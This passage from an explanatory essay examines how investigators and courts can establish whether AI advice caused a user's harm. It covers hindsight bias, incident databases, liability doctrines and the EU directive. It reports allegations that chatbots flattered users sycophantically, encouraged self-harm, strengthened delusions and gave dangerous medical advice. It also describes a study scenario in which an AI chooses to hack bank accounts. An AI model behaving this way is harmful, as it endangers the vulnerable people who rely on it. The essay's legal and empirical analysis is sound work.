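Records from before the conversation come closer to showing the unaided decision. Perhaps Omar had filled in the withdrawal form the day before, or had told his sister that he would cash in the pension unless the tax was high. Jake Moffatt's earlier search for bereavement fares helped persuade the adjudicator in the Air Canada case. But people often abandon half-completed forms, and many ask a chatbot before they have written anything down.

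An investigator can also compare the advice with what the person then wrote. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, did this with plans for events such as a camping trip, after deleting a key step from each of the AI's plans. People who chose to get the AI's advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss important information. A step missing from both plans suggests that the person's plan came from the AI's, although someone planning alone might have forgotten the same step.

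Omar's memory may be unreliable even about where an idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each, using a chatbot for some of this work. A week later, the participants tried to remember which parts of the work they had used it for.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Remembered the idea's source correctly |
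|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Person alone | 92.4% |
| Person alone | With the chatbot | 64.0% |
| With the chatbot | With the chatbot | 79.3% |
| With the chatbot | Person alone | 37.7% |

People did worst with ideas they had come up with using the chatbot's help and then written up themselves, which is much like taking advice and acting on it. In the two mixed conditions, they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Omar might remember a decision about his pension better than an idea about plastic waste. But he has to answer a harder question, about what he would have done without the advice, and if he is suing, he has a reason to answer it in his own favour.

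### Expert review and hindsight

A pensions expert who says of Omar's case, "I would not have made that mistake," already knows about the tax bill. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that reviewers who know the right diagnosis overestimate how likely it seemed at the time. If an AI was involved, reviewers with this bias will tend to blame it for errors that would have happened anyway.

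Hindsight can change how a specialist reads an image. In an abstract from the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*, Godden, Russell and colleagues describe nine readers who looked again at mammograms they had originally passed as normal, from women who had since been diagnosed with cancer. In 53 of 85 instances, the reader now wanted to call the woman back for tests. If an AI had advised them the first time, the second reading might have looked like proof that they would have found the cancer without the AI. The study covered only cancers that were visible at least in hindsight, so the share would be lower among all missed cancers.

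Knowing the outcome also affects whether people consider a decision wrong. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored decisions in six written cases. They gave an average of 5.25 out of 10 when the case ended badly and 6.26 when it ended well, although the versions of each case differed only in the last sentence.

Lehner and Yeo add that experts tend to be overconfident about their own accuracy. They therefore expect experts to overestimate how often AI causes errors and underestimate how often it prevents them. They cite a malpractice case, which didn't involve AI, against a radiologist who had missed a cancer. The defence argued that radiologists who said they would have seen it were judging with hindsight. The plaintiff still won more than $800,000.

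### Giving the same case to other people

An investigator can avoid much of this bias by giving the case to people who don't know how it ended. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study in which radiologists who knew that cancer was found later judged more of the images suspicious than radiologists who read them in routine work. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* mixed in 90 normal mammograms so that reviewers wouldn't expect a cancer every time. Its three reviewers had never used AI in regular screening, so their readings didn't reflect habits picked up from it.

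One reviewer isn't enough, because whether an error looks avoidable can depend on who reviews it. For *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists reread 110 examinations that had originally seemed clear, without knowing that the women had later been diagnosed with cancer. All five passed 53 of the examinations, and at least one flagged each of the other 57.

Suppose the investigator describes Omar's situation to 100 people like him, without showing them the chatbot's answer, and 20 say they would cash in the pension. Omar's own chance of cashing it in without the chatbot may have been higher than 20%, because he did cash it in and so may have been keener to do so than most people. The investigator needs a second group of 100 similar people who also see the chatbot's answer. If 60 of them say they would cash in the pension, the investigator can apply the bounds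 on the probability of necessity to Omar's case. The advice caused at least 40 of the 60 errors, so the probability that it caused Omar's is between 67% and 100%.

This works only if the people resemble Omar and know what he knew. They should also be free to use whatever he would have used without the chatbot, such as a search engine. Even then, they aren't deciding about their own money.

### Who asks for advice

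People who ask an AI for advice may be less sure of themselves or in more trouble than people who don't, and may therefore make more mistakes whether or not they get advice. Comparing the two groups is easy because companies already have records of use, but a difference in their mistakes may not be due to the advice.

In Colombatto and colleagues' first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's advice. They asked for it more when they had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI, and those who declined it became more confident in themselves. A second study with 300 people assigned the advice at random and found that the advice made people more confident in themselves, the opposite of what the first study might have suggested.

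Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, in about one in 300 conversations. Signs of harm were more common when users were more vulnerable. Claude may have had more influence on vulnerable users, but even without advice, people in a crisis probably make more decisions they regret.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that participants were less likely to want to talk to an AI about moral or strategic decisions than about others. An experiment that gives people advice on every decision may therefore misestimate the AI's effect on the decisions they choose to bring to it.

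Researchers can adjust for recorded differences such as age and education, but they seldom know how worried or unsure someone was before asking.

### Which errors come to light

Even if reviewers judged every case correctly, they would get a distorted picture, because organisations investigate failures much more often than successes. Lehner and Yeo show how much this could matter with an invented example of doctors who use AI to look for cancer. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. With the AI, the doctors miss 40 cancers and raise 160 false alarms, compared with 55 and 180 unaided.

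| Effect of the AI | Cases per 1,000 | Chance of discovery | Cases discovered | Value to the hospital if discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes a missed cancer | 10 | 80% | 8 | −30 |
| Catches a cancer the doctor would have missed | 25 | 1% | 0.25 | +5 |
| Causes a false alarm | 70 | 10% | 7 | −2 |
| Prevents a false alarm | 90 | 1% | 0.9 | +5 |

The AI leads doctors to catch two and a half times as many cancers as it causes them to miss. But a missed cancer usually leads to a review, while hardly anyone investigates a correct diagnosis, so the hospital discovers 32 misses caused by the AI for every catch it caused.

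Lehner and Yeo then calculate whether the hospital should use the AI. They give each outcome a value, whoever or whatever caused it: 2 for finding a cancer, −10 for missing one, −1 for a false alarm and 1 for correctly clearing a patient. The average per patient is 0.18 without the AI and 0.40 with it. To this they add the consequences of discovering what the AI caused, such as a lawsuit or good publicity. For missed cancers, that is 0.01 × 0.8 × (−30) = −0.24. All four rows together come to about −0.25, which leaves the hospital with

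0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15.

That is less than the 0.18 the hospital gets without the AI, so it would do better not to use the system, even though the system more than doubles the value of its decisions' outcomes.

Lehner and Yeo chose these numbers only as an illustration, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If the hospital discovered fewer than about 71% of AI-caused misses, using the AI would be better. The calculation also assumes that reviewers blame the AI only for misses it really caused. In another 30 patients per 1,000, the doctors miss cancer with or without the AI. If hindsight led reviewers to blame the AI for six of these misses, at the same cost of 30 each, the hospital's 0.15 would fall below zero.

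The paper's real example is Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In 2023, Cruise published a comparison in which its cars were at fault in 94% fewer accidents than human ride-hail drivers. About a week later, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. A human driver would presumably not have dragged the pedestrian. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere. Nobody could identify the people who would have been hit if a human had been driving instead of a robotaxi.

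### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents have the same problem on a larger scale. They consist mostly of news reports, so an entry shows that someone has connected an AI system with a harm, but not that anyone has tested whether the harm would have happened without the AI. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these databases lack the activity logs and system details needed to investigate causes.

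The OECD runs one such database. Its entry *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* describes what appears to be one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments on film trivia. An AI-generated note classifies it as an incident because of "direct harm to human cognitive health". The experiment showed that access to the AI caused wrong answers, but nobody measured the participants' health. The OECD warns that entries don't represent its official views.

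Counting incidents doesn't establish how much the AI's advice contributed to them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a rising count can mean more reporting, more use of AI or more harm per use. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Because a single entry can cover many conversations, the estimated number of such conversations rose far more, from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the twelve entries came from chatbot safety tests. The search also counted what chatbots wrote whether or not it changed what anyone did.

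Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating harm and use separately. If incidents double while use triples, harm per use falls by a third. But harm per use could rise because more people in a crisis have started using chatbots, even if the answers make nobody worse off.

Some harms hardly appear in these databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children and notes that gradual harms, such as growing dependence, rarely produce an event that anyone reports. Every account came from someone other than the child, such as a journalist or a litigant.

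### Keeping better records

Organisations can make later investigations much easier by recording a person's first judgment before showing them the AI's advice. This baseline is imperfect, because people may put less effort into an answer they expect to revise, but it is far better than guessing after an accident what they would have decided alone. In Lehner and Yeo's simulations, patients and the hospital both benefited when doctors decided first and consulted the AI only if they were unsure. However, the simulation of this arrangement also halved the cost of a discovered AI-caused miss, so the order of the decisions may not account for all of the benefit.

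Before it answers, a chatbot could similarly ask Omar what he is inclined to do. Because chatbots tend to agree with their users, the company should store his reply without showing it to the model.

An organisation can also withhold advice in a random share of low-stakes cases while recording what the AI would have recommended, as the Dane County court did. Suppose a bank's staff use an AI to answer 20,000 routine questions a year. Withholding the advice for 5% of them gives the bank 1,000 unaided answers. If 20% of those are wrong, the margin of error on that rate is about 2.5 percentage points. The bank can also use these cases to check whether first answers are a good baseline. If 25% of first answers are wrong but only 20% of final answers without advice are, staff correct some of their own mistakes, and comparing first answers with aided ones would give the AI too much credit. The results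 may not apply to more serious decisions, or to staff who have never used the AI.

A third approach is to stop using the AI as an adviser. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors are independent. For every 1,000 cases, the records would show the following.

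| First person | AI | Second person | Cases | Compared with the first person deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not needed | 560 | Right both ways |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 98 | Right both ways |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 42 | Error caused by using the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 168 | Error prevented |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 72 | Error that would have happened anyway |
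| Wrong | Wrong | Not needed | 60 | Error that would have happened anyway |

The final decision is right in 826 cases and wrong in 174. Once the correct answer is known, an investigator can look up which of those errors would have happened without the AI's advice, because the first person's answer is on record and the AI can't have influenced it.

Berger and colleagues tested the method on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and rearrests. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). When the AI disagreed with people's first answer and was right, those who received its advice switched only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases.

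When the AI was wrong, the method's accuracy was 11.89 points lower than that of people with AI advice and 17.19 points lower than that of people alone. People who received wrong advice that contradicted their answer kept their own answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, perhaps because these cases were hard for everyone. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

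It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by combining answers people had already given, and people might take less care if they know someone else may settle the matter. Someone like Omar, deciding at home, would also have to find a second person to ask.

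## What causal evidence can support in law and accountability

To win a negligence case against the company whose chatbot misled him about his pension, Omar must prove that the chatbot's advice caused his mistake and that the company was at fault, for example because it knew that the chatbot got tax questions wrong and released it anyway. A company can cause harm without being at fault, such as when its chatbot repeats an error from a government website that no reasonable amount of testing would have caught.

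An adviser can also be negligent without causing any harm. In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a night watchman came to a hospital vomiting after drinking tea, and the doctor on duty sent him home without examining him. The watchman died of arsenic poisoning. The judge found the doctor negligent, but the hospital didn't have to pay, because treatment would have come too late to save the watchman. Similarly, careless advice that reached Omar after he had sent off his form would have caused nothing.

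Seven lawsuits described by Fortune (2025) allege that OpenAI released its model GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". If true, this is strong evidence of fault, but it doesn't show what any of the seven users would have done if OpenAI had waited.

Fault also affects the comparison, because a court deciding a negligence case asks what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. That may differ from what would have happened without the AI. A careful company might have given Omar the correct rule or told him to check with the tax office. If such an answer would have prevented his mistake, he could win even if he would have made the same mistake without a chatbot.

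### Factual cause and substantial factors

Courts usually begin with the but-for test for what lawyers call factual cause. Someone who sues must normally show that, more likely than not, the harm would have been avoided without the defendant's conduct. Some courts, including California's, ask jurors whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. California's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause.

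The substantial-factor test sounds easier to meet than the but-for test, but the jury instruction usually adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. For most AI advice, the two tests therefore give the same answer. They can differ when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm, as when both the chatbot and Tom told Nadia that ibuprofen was safe. The judge can then leave out the added sentence, and jurors can find that both contributed. The test helps Omar less if he had already decided to cash in his pension, because the company will say that he needed no further reason to do it.

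### The user's choice as an intervening cause

A company can concede that its AI's advice made a difference and still argue that the user's own decision broke the chain of causation between the advice and the harm. Courts often ask whether the defendant could have foreseen what the user did. The company's argument is weak against ordinary claims about bad advice, because someone who acts on an answer about tax is using it as intended. It is stronger if the user ignored a clear warning or used general information to commit a crime.

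Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned, and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Neither argument depends on what he would have done without ChatGPT, so a court could accept both even if the conversations contributed to the shooting.

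Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that ended other people's responsibility for the death. They made exceptions when the defendant had caused the person's mental condition or had a duty to protect them, as a psychiatric hospital does. Families can argue that these exceptions should also apply when a chatbot talks with a distressed person for months, and the developer can reply that it never took that person into its care.

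One user's conversations can lead to both kinds of claim. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), a state case centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to her death and a federal case on whether it contributed to his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case, doubting that the state case would resolve all of its issues. Evidence that ChatGPT strengthened Soelberg's delusions would be relevant to both cases, but the answers could differ, because without the advice he might still have killed his mother but not himself, or himself but not his mother.

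### Losing a chance

Bad advice often makes a good outcome less likely without ruling it out. Scott Winters, the former pastor, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before his pulmonary embolism. Suppose someone in a similar position would have had a 40% chance of avoiding serious injury with prompt care, but had a 10% chance after the delay. If that person is injured and sues, they lose under the usual standard, because they would probably have been injured even with prompt care.

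Some US states let patients claim for the lost chance itself. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), Washington's Supreme Court allowed a claim over a late diagnosis that had reduced a lung cancer patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. Under one common method, the person in the example would receive 30% of the full damages. Other courts have rejected this approach, including the Florida Supreme Court in *Gooding v. University Hospital Building* (1984) and a California appeal court in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991). Those two rulings matter for Winters, who is from Florida and has sued in California, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

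Courts that compensate for lost chances may still require claimants to prove what they themselves would probably have done. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), solicitors had failed to warn a client about a risk in a takeover. The English Court of Appeal required the client to prove that, with proper advice, it would probably have tried to renegotiate. The client then had to show only a real chance that the other side would have agreed. Under this rule, the injured man in the example would have to prove that he would probably have gone to a doctor. He would receive the whole 30% if the probability that he would have gone was 60%, but nothing if it was 45%.

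### Why some courts ask for a doubled risk

Often the only evidence about what a claimant would have done or suffered otherwise comes from studies of other people. Some US courts then ask whether the exposure at least doubled the risk. Zhang and colleagues cite *In re Silicone Gel Breast Implants Products Liability Litigation* (2004), where a federal court in California required a doubled risk to prove that implants had caused a particular woman's illness, such as breast cancer. If the exposed and unexposed groups are otherwise alike, a doubled risk means the exposure caused at least half of the cases among exposed people. A court can treat that as meeting the "more likely than not" standard, although strictly the risk should more than double.

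Now take a million users of a chatbot whose advice raises their error rate from 10% to 12%. Without the advice, 100,000 of them would have erred, and with it 120,000 do. The advice added 20,000 errors. If it never prevented any (monotonicity), the probability that it caused a particular error is

20,000 / 120,000 = 1/6, or about 17%.

If all 120,000 people sue and have no other evidence, all of them should lose. The company then pays nothing, even if everyone in court agrees that it caused 20,000 mistakes.

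A ratio below two doesn't prove that the advice was an unlikely cause, though, because without monotonicity the one in six is only a lower bound. Suppose the error rates are still 10% and 12%, but the chatbot also prevented 45,000 errors. It must then have caused 65,000 to bring the total to 120,000, so the probability that it caused a typical error is 54%.

The ratio also describes an average user, whereas a court has records about the individual. If the company's logs show that the chatbot gave a wrong answer to only 30,000 of the people who erred, and the extra errors all came from wrong answers, the probability that the chatbot caused the error is two thirds for each of those 30,000 and zero for the other 90,000. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court required a more than doubled risk but said that a smaller ratio could be combined with other evidence about the individual.

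The result also depends on what the advice is compared with. The 10% is the error rate without the chatbot. Suppose a carefully tested version of the same chatbot would have reduced errors to 5%. Compared with that version, the faulty one added 70,000 errors, and the probability that the fault caused a particular error is 7/12, or 58%. Everyone who sued could then win. If the careful version would have reduced errors only to 11%, the probability is 1/12. An expert who gives a court a risk ratio should therefore say what the company would otherwise have done.

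A count of errors over a fixed period can also miss harm. If advice makes someone cash in a pension this year instead of next year, a study that counts withdrawals over two years will show no effect for that person, even if withdrawing earlier cost them a great deal in tax.

### Paying in proportion

Courts could avoid the all-or-nothing result by making the company pay each claimant in proportion to the probability that its advice caused their loss. If each of the 120,000 people who erred lost £1,000, the company would pay nothing under the usual rule, even though its advice caused £20 million of harm. Proportional liability would make it pay each person about £167, or £20 million in total. The usual rule can also make a company pay too much. If the advice had raised errors from 10% to 21%, the probability that it caused any given claimant's loss would be 52%, and the company would owe £210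 million for £110 million of harm.

So proportional liability gives the company the right incentive to fix its chatbot, but it compensates people badly. The 20,000 people the advice misled each receive only a sixth of their loss, and 100,000 others receive money for mistakes they would have made anyway. Few people would go to court for £167 unless they could sue as a group.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) is a partial precedent. The women who sued said that a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy had given them cancer, but they could not identify its manufacturer. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from several manufacturers according to each one's share of the market. Courts have been more reluctant to divide damages when it is uncertain whether anyone other than the claimant was responsible for the mistake, as is often the case with AI advice.

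Proportional liability also requires a probability that experiments may not supply. Without monotonicity, the probability in the example could be anything from 17% to 100%. It can also depend on how the court defines an error. Chaoge and colleagues warn that turning an amount, such as a financial loss, into a yes-or-no outcome makes the result sensitive to the chosen threshold. Suppose that advice raises the share of people who lose at least £1,000 from 10% to 12%, and the share who lose at least £5,000 from 1% to 3%. Assuming monotonicity, the advice was necessary for one sixth of the losses of at least £1,000 and two thirds of those of at least £5,000, and a £6,000 loss belongs to both groups.

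A court would also have to decide how to treat errors the advice prevented. In the 100-case example, errors fell from 30 to 28, but the advice may have caused 12 of the 28 and prevented 14 others. If the company pays only for a net increase in errors, those 12 people get nothing. If it pays for all 12 and gets no credit for the 14, it may withdraw a chatbot that helps more people than it harms. The first rule is better for deterring harmful products, and the second is better for compensating people.

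### Regulating the average

A regulator that only wants to reduce errors can avoid these problems, because it doesn't need to know which errors the advice caused. It could require the company to run a randomized trial before releasing the chatbot. With about 7,500 people in each group, the trial would measure the difference between 10% and 12% to within about one percentage point. The regulator could then demand changes or fine the company in proportion to the extra harm.

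That works for common mistakes with modest consequences, but not for deaths, which are too rare for most trials to measure and which no trial could ethically risk causing. A regulator would have to rely on intermediate results, such as how often a chatbot responds badly to simulated users in a crisis, without knowing exactly how many deaths an improvement would prevent. Fines also don't compensate anyone unless the law requires it.

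US states are suing without waiting for individual claims to succeed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August. State consumer protection laws often allow penalties for deceptive practices without proof that a particular customer was harmed, so a state may be able to win even if none of the 120,000 users could.

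### The European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault. It counts software as a product, including software that a business supplies for free. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so claims about older products stay under the 1985 rules.

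The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It also covers financial losses that result from such damage, but not purely financial losses. Nadia could claim if the ibuprofen made her bleed. Omar could not claim for his tax bill, and a European customer in Jake Moffatt's position could not claim for an air fare. They would have to rely on national contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

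Claimants must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
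- If the claimant faces excessive difficulty, for example because the technology is complex, it is enough to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. The approach has some precedent. As Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017) that national courts could infer from "serious, specific and consistent" presumptions that a vaccine caused an illness, even without a scientific consensus.

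The second presumption could reverse the result in the million-user example. Suppose the errors are about medicines and lead to injuries. If a court finds that the chatbot is defective and that the injuries are typical of its defect, it presumes causation for each claimant. The company could reply that five out of six would have been injured anyway. The directive doesn't specify whether such a statistic is enough to rebut the presumption in an individual case, and national courts may disagree. If it isn't enough, the company could have to pay for many injuries that its advice did not cause.

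Nadia would first have to show that the chatbot was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. One wrong answer may not prove that. Companies may also argue that a wrong answer is information rather than a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product, even though its column had injured a reader by advising people to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The new directive's preamble also says that information is not a product, although software is. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's advice counts as information or software.

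If Nadia gets past these obstacles, the company can't reduce what it owes by pointing out that Tom gave her the same bad advice, because its liability doesn't fall when a third party also contributed to the damage. But a court may reduce or refuse her compensation if she was also at fault, for instance because she ignored the warning on the packet.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Even if adopted, the directive would have done little for people like Omar, because its preamble excluded cases in which a person considers an AI's advice and then acts. The preamble's rationale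 was that causation is no harder to prove in those cases than in cases without AI. Omar would have much the same problem proving causation if a human adviser had misled him, but the problem would still be serious.

### The chatbot death cases

The best-known lawsuit over AI advice is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful information and drew him further into despair, whereas a trusted person might have shown concern and encouraged him to get professional help (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Because they compare ChatGPT with a caring human adviser, their claim doesn't depend only on what Adam would have done if he had talked to nobody.

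OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It says in a court filing that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

Earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that a person would have died even without the chatbot, but they don't prove it, because many people who have such thoughts never act on them. They may also make someone easier to influence. The referrals show that ChatGPT gave some good advice, but not whether he would have survived if it had refused to continue or had alerted someone. A jury would have to weigh this evidence along with the rest of the record.

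*Raine* is now part of a much larger proceeding. The court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the families' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By the start of December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

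OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would free it from strict product liability. The families say it is a product and that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety, are defects. If the families win this argument, they won't have to prove negligence, but they will still have to prove causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and on the facts of each case.

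One of the newer claimants is Charbel Habib, whose son Mathias died at 15. The San Francisco Focal quotes him as saying, "If my son knew that there was a risk, he wouldn't have touched it." His claim is about what would have happened if OpenAI had warned its users. A court would have to ask whether Mathias would have read and heeded a warning, which is a separate question from what he would have done if ChatGPT had answered him differently.

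In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that a journalist called the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment", because a well-developed body of law applies once a chatbot counts as a product. But the judge decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

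No court seems to have reached a verdict on causation in any of these deaths. Cases about medical advice may be easier to decide because the advice can be more specific. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, from Law360, describes a case in which parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medicine that controlled her seizures. If the records show that she followed the schedule, OpenAI could hardly say that the advice had no influence. It could still argue that she had already decided to stop the medicine. The court would then have to ask whether, without the chatbot's schedule, she would have stopped in the same way or asked a doctor first.

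### How observers assign cause and blame

Jurors may not reason about causation as statisticians do. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States to read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking. In another, the user asked it only to make money, and the AI chose to hack. In the third, the AI chose both the goal and the method. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI each caused the losses and deserved blame.

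| Who chose the goal and the method | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose both | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI the method | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants also rated how likely the losses would have been without the user's contribution, and without the AI's. When the user had chosen both the goal and the method, the two ratings did not differ significantly. Yet participants judged the user to be much more of a cause than the AI, so they weren't simply applying the but-for test. They seem to have given more causal weight to whoever had freely chosen to do something wrong.

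When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person carried it out, participants judged the person to be more of a cause. This arrangement is closer to advice, and the result suggests that jurors may be quick to hold users responsible for acting on what a chatbot tells them. In another experiment, adding the AI's developer to the story made people see the user as less of a cause, but it did not make them see the AI as less of one. A claimant's lawyer therefore has a reason to talk about the chatbot's developer. However, these experiments used short stories about an obvious crime, while real jurors hear weeks of evidence and receive instructions about the law.

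Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to act as jurors in a negligence case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. People were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. They were more lenient if they also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

In the version where the AI was right, it didn't cause the error, since following it would have prevented the error. People seem to have used its answer as evidence that a competent radiologist would have seen the abnormality. That can be reasonable, but an AI that flags many healthy scans will also flag some cancers that a careful radiologist would miss. Doctors who expect jurors to reason this way may follow the AI's false alarms to protect themselves, and so make more errors caused by wrong advice.

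### What each side could fairly be asked to show

Under a fair rule, each party would provide the evidence it can most easily produce. Developers can test how often people make mistakes with their system, with a safer version of it and without it, which no individual user can do. They also know which errors they found before release and what they did about them. A developer that argues users would have erred anyway could be asked to support this with an experiment on similar people and questions. The directive only partly achieves this, because it requires companies to disclose evidence they already have, and a company that never ran the experiment has no results to disclose. Courts could reasonably be less willing to accept "they would have done it anyway" from a company that could have tested the claim cheaply and chose not to.

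A chatbot's developer shouldn't have to prove that the chatbot's advice never contributed to an error, because nobody could prove that about any adviser. A good average result shouldn't be a complete defence either, since the chatbot may still have misled the person who is suing.

Hospitals, banks and other organisations that deploy an AI know what their staff or customers would otherwise have used. They can be asked to show why they chose the system, what help it replaced, and whether they checked its results on their own cases. If they recorded staff's judgments before showing them the AI's advice, or withheld the advice in some cases at random, they can also estimate how often staff would have made the same mistake alone. This would be reasonable to expect of a hospital with thousands of similar cases a year, but not of a small accountancy firm that uses a chatbot occasionally.

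Users can show what they asked, what the chatbot answered and what they did next. They can also be asked for anything that reveals their earlier intentions, including messages that hurt their case, and the directive lets companies request such evidence too. These requests can be intrusive, especially when a family is suing over a death, so courts should limit them to what bears on the decision. Courts can't expect users to prove with certainty what they would have done otherwise. Moffatt's conduct before and after the trip helped win a small claim. Someone who claims millions for a lifelong injury should expect a court to ask for more evidence, but the developer will usually hold much of it.
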